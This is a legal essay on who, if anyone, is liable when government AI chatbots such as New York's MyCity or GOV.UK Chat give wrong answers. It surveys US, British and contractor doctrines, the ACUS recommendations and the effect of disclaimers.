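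The Federal Tort Claims Act also limits claims for damages. It lets people sue the United States for many kinds of negligence by its employees, but it excludes claims "arising out of" misrepresentation. In *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), the Supreme Court applied the exclusion to careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones, so a home buyer who had relied on a faulty government appraisal recovered nothing. A veteran who missed a benefit because a chatbot gave wrong information would probably lose for the same reason.

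The exclusion doesn't cover every case that involves a false statement. In *Block v. Neal* (1983), the Court allowed a homeowner to sue an agency that had carelessly supervised the construction of her house, because her claim was about the supervision, not anything the agency had told her. A patient whose VA doctor relied on a false AI summary could similarly sue over negligent treatment.

### The British routes

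A person in Britain has three possible routes, with different remedies. One is legitimate expectation, a rule of public law under which a court can hold a public body to a promise. In 1999 the Court of Appeal used it to stop a health authority from closing a care home where it had promised severely disabled residents a home for life. The promise must be clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualifications, and a person who asks about tax must have disclosed all the important facts. A successful claimant can have a decision overturned but normally gets no damages. The claim must begin promptly, and within three months at the latest.

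The parent who asked GOV.UK Chat about Tax-Free Childcare and an income of £100,000 hadn't mentioned other income, and the service warned that answers needed checking. The Government Digital Service ran the chatbot but the tax authority runs the scheme, so the parent would also have to explain why one body's answer should bind the other. Even a promise with none of these problems would not normally let the tax authority pay someone Parliament had excluded.

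A person can recover damages for negligent misstatement, which resembles the claim in *Moffatt*. The House of Lords recognised it for financial losses in *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), but the claimant lost because the bank had given its advice "without responsibility". British courts are reluctant to impose a duty of care on officials who administer taxes and benefits. They have been more willing when an official takes charge of someone's particular problem. In *Welton v. North Cornwall District Council* (1997), an environmental health officer told the owners of a guest house to carry out expensive building work, most of which the law didn't require, and the council had to compensate them.

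Damages could also avoid paying a benefit to someone who isn't entitled to it. If the childcare answer had stated the income limit, a parent slightly over it could have paid more into a pension and stayed eligible. The loss would then be the support the parent could have kept, up to £2,000 a year for most children. The parent would still have to show that the government had taken responsibility for the answer and that relying on it was reasonable.

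The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman is probably the most practical of the three. It investigates complaints that poor administration by a government department caused an injustice. The service is free and the complainant doesn't need to prove a legal duty of care, but a complaint about a department normally has to go through a member of Parliament. The ombudsman can recommend an apology, a change in procedure or compensation. Departments usually comply but don't have to. In 2024 the ombudsman recommended payments for women whom the government had been too slow to tell about a higher pension age, and that December the government refused to pay.

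### A shopkeeper who stopped accepting cash

Suppose a New York shopkeeper asked the MyCity chatbot in March 2024 whether he could refuse cash, and it told him he could, as it had told reporters. Suppose he then spent $600 on new card terminals and put up a "cards only" sign, and the city fined him $1,000, the maximum for a first violation of its law.

The shopkeeper is unlikely to escape the $1,000 fine, because New York courts almost never use estoppel to stop a city from enforcing its laws. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), a developer had relied on a city permit for a 31-storey building in an area where the rules allowed 19. The state's highest court let the city revoke the permit for the extra floors, partly because a careful developer would have discovered the mistake. The developer eventually had to remove 12 storeys, a much larger loss than the shopkeeper's fine.

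A constitutional argument is slightly more promising for the shopkeeper. In *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned a civil rights demonstrator's conviction for protesting near a courthouse, because the police had told him he could stand there. Punishing him for following their instructions would have been a kind of entrapment. The shopkeeper could argue that the city can't invite people to ask its chatbot about the law and then fine them for relying on its answers. But he faces a civil fine rather than a criminal conviction, and he got his answer from a page that warned of errors rather than from officers at the scene.

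A person fined after a city chatbot misled him should ask the city to withdraw the fine and show it a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. If the hearing officer has discretion over the amount, the screenshot may at least persuade the officer to reduce it. Without a screenshot, the person may have no proof of what the chatbot told him.

He would have to sue to recover the $600 for the terminals, or the fine if he has paid it. The Federal Tort Claims Act doesn't protect cities, but New York law sets its own limits on their liability. A city isn't liable for officials' discretionary decisions, and it is liable for other careless acts only if it owed the injured person a special duty beyond its duty to the public. In *McLean v. City of New York* (2009), a mother chose a childcare provider from the city's list of registered providers, and her child suffered a brain injury there. The city had wrongly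 renewed the provider's registration despite complaints, but the mother lost because the city had made no promise to her.

The shopkeeper had direct contact with the city's chatbot, and it answered his own question, so he is a little closer to showing that the city owed him a special duty. The city would reply that its choice of chatbot was discretionary and that its warning made it unreasonable to rely on the answer. He must also give the city formal notice of his claim within 90 days, and that deadline may pass before the fine arrives.

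| Supplier | Possible claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Integrator | It carelessly wrote the prompt or set up the search | New York law requires a close relationship, similar to a contract, before someone can recover for careless words, and the shopkeeper never dealt with the company |
| Cloud host | It supplied a faulty service | The same lack of a relationship, and the servers may have worked exactly as promised |
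| Model maker | The model was a defective product | Product liability generally doesn't cover purely financial loss, and he would have to show that the model caused the error |

The requirement of a close relationship has a reasonable purpose, since without it one careless sentence could make a company liable to everyone who read it, for any amount. But the rule fits a newspaper better than a chatbot, because the chatbot's supplier knows that people will ask about their own affairs and act on the replies.

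A lawyer charging $300 an hour would use up the whole $1,600 in less than six hours. Small claims proceedings are cheaper, but he would still need evidence about a system he can't inspect.

### When a contractor can blame the government

A contractor may also argue that it only followed the government's instructions. For federal contractors, this defence comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). The company had built dikes in the Missouri River for the government, and the work washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farmland. The Supreme Court held that the company wasn't liable because the government had validly authorised the work and the company had stayed within its instructions.

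The Court clarified the defence on 25 February 2026 in *GEO Group v. Menocal*, in an opinion reproduced by FindLaw. GEO runs a private immigration detention centre in Colorado. Former detainees sued over unpaid cleaning and a work programme that paid $1 a day, and GEO claimed that the government's immunity protected it. All nine justices rejected its attempt to appeal before trial. *Yearsley* gives a contractor a defence it can use to show that it acted lawfully, but not immunity from being sued. A contractor that loses the argument early in a case must therefore wait for the final judgment to appeal.

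The GEO ruling makes such cases more expensive for contractors to fight, and Law360's *How Justices' GEO Ruling Resets Gov't Contractor Litigation* (2026) predicts that it will affect how they price risk. The ruling doesn't give a misled person a new claim. The MyCity integrator worked for a city, so the federal defence would not normally apply to the shopkeeper's case.

For a federal chatbot, the defence would depend on who wrote the faulty instruction. The trial court rejected GEO's argument because the contract did not require GEO to adopt its work rules, which the company had developed itself. An integrator that chose to make a chatbot answer without asking questions would be in a similar position. If the agency had ordered that instruction in writing, the integrator would have a much better defence. The person who sued could then recover nothing from either, because the contractor followed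 orders and the misrepresentation exclusion protects the agency. Dated versions of the system prompt would be important evidence for both sides.

### How officials see automated advice

From 2019 through 2023, the American law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied how federal agencies use chatbots and similar tools to explain the law. They reviewed such tools across the federal government and interviewed agency lawyers and technology experts, using prepared questions with room for follow-up. *Simplexity in Automated Legal Guidance* (Blank and Osofsky 2025) describes this research. "Simplexity" is their word for presenting complicated law as if it were simple, without changing the law itself.

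*Redesigning Automated Legal Guidance* (The Regulatory Review, 2022), the professors' summary of their findings, reports that many officials believed the tools carried little legal risk because they provided only "information" and were not a source of law. The officials were right about the tools' legal status. But millions of people a year use such tools to find out what the law requires, and the shopkeeper had no reason to distinguish between information about the cash rule and the rule itself. Interviews can show what officials assume, but not how many users receive wrong answers or lose money.

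The professors did part of the work for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that recommends improvements to government procedure. ACUS's *Automated Legal Guidance at Federal Agencies* (2022) contains 20 recommendations, including that agencies should offer access to a human when the tool can't help, let users report errors, and keep a searchable public archive that explains each update.

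Three recommendations deal directly with reliance. Agencies should let users obtain a record of the conversation that shows the date and time. They should consider whether relying on the tool in good faith should be a defence against penalties, and announce their answer prominently. An agency that reserves the right to depart from the tool's advice should also say so in the user's written record.

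The recommendations aren't binding, and the one about penalties is only that agencies consider the matter. ACUS adopted them in June 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Its advice to publish all of a tool's questions and answers works for replies that staff have written in advance, but not for a model that composes a new one each time. Agencies can still follow the advice about records. America.gov, for example, promises not to save conversations, but it could offer a button for users to download their own.

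### Whether people should be able to rely on the answer

American law already protects some people who follow official advice. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, must cancel a penalty caused by its own wrong written advice if the taxpayer asked a specific question in writing, supplied accurate facts and reasonably relied on the reply. The taxpayer still owes the tax. In 1947, Congress also gave a defence to employers who relied in good faith on certain written interpretations of wage law. Neither rule clearly covers advice from a chatbot. The tax rule, for example, refers to advice from an "officer or employee" of the IRS.

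Extending that protection to chatbots would be fairer to people who can't afford an adviser. A taxpayer who follows an accountant's mistaken advice can sometimes escape a penalty by showing that the reliance was reasonable. Treating someone worse for believing the government's own website is hard to justify. Relief would also give agencies a financial reason to test their assistants, since they would lose penalty revenue when the answers were wrong.

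The main objection is that if a chatbot could commit the Treasury to a payment, a faulty prompt could create spending that no legislature had approved, and 10,000 identical errors could cost millions. The Court in *Richmond* also worried that agencies facing such claims would give the public less information. These are strong arguments against paying benefits to people who don't qualify, but much weaker ones against cancelling a fine, because the city isn't spending anything and the shopkeeper asked the city about the rule before breaking it.

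Under the rule of law, a chatbot's answer can't change a statute, and two shops on the same street shouldn't have different duties because they received different answers. Other people's rights may also be at stake. An employer who took workers' tips on the chatbot's advice should have to return them, and a landlord shouldn't be able to keep refusing housing vouchers because of such advice.

People could also abuse a relief rule by repeating a question until they got the answer they wanted. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, someone who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. The repeated questions would appear in complete logs but not in a single screenshot.

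A narrow rule would deal with most of these objections. An agency would cancel the penalty, but not the underlying duty, for someone who asked an honest question, gave the relevant facts and followed the answer. The protection would end when the person learned the correct rule, and it would not affect anyone else's right to compensation. The shopkeeper would have to accept cash from the next morning but would owe no fine. He would still bear the $600 cost of the terminals, which seems tolerable given that a city could adopt the rule without waiting for the courts to change the law of estoppel.

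### What a disclaimer does

Government chatbots almost always warn users to check their answers. The legal effect of the warning depends on the kind of claim.

| Setting | Effect of a warning that answers may be wrong |
|---|---|
| Customer's claim for negligent misrepresentation, as in *Moffatt* | Could make reliance less reasonable, but the tribunal did not have to decide this |
| German unfair competition law | General knowledge that AI makes mistakes did not excuse the clinic |
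| Claim for money from the US Treasury | Makes little difference, because *Richmond* bars payments that Congress hasn't authorised |
| Claim that New York City owed a special duty | Helps the city argue that the user shouldn't have relied on the answer |
| British claim of legitimate expectation | Probably defeats the claim, because the promise is no longer unqualified |
| British claim for negligent misstatement | Can prevent a duty from arising, but a notice excluding liability must be fair or reasonable |

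Britain's fairness requirement applies to public bodies as well as companies. A court might accept a general warning on a free service that answers thousands of different questions. It might be less willing to do so if the agency knew its chatbot kept giving the same wrong answer and relied on the warning instead of correcting the answer.

Disclaimers are strongest as a legal defence where people most need protection. Unlike a customer who reads a company's terms and can often go elsewhere, a shopkeeper can't choose which city enforces the cash rule. A disclaimer also shifts the risk of an error to people who, because they never receive an official decision, don't get the procedures that would come with a formal refusal.

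An honest warning would at least state the consequence of relying on a wrong answer. New York told people not to treat the chatbot's replies as legal advice, which a busy shop owner could take for routine caution. "The city may fine you even if you follow this answer" would have been much clearer.
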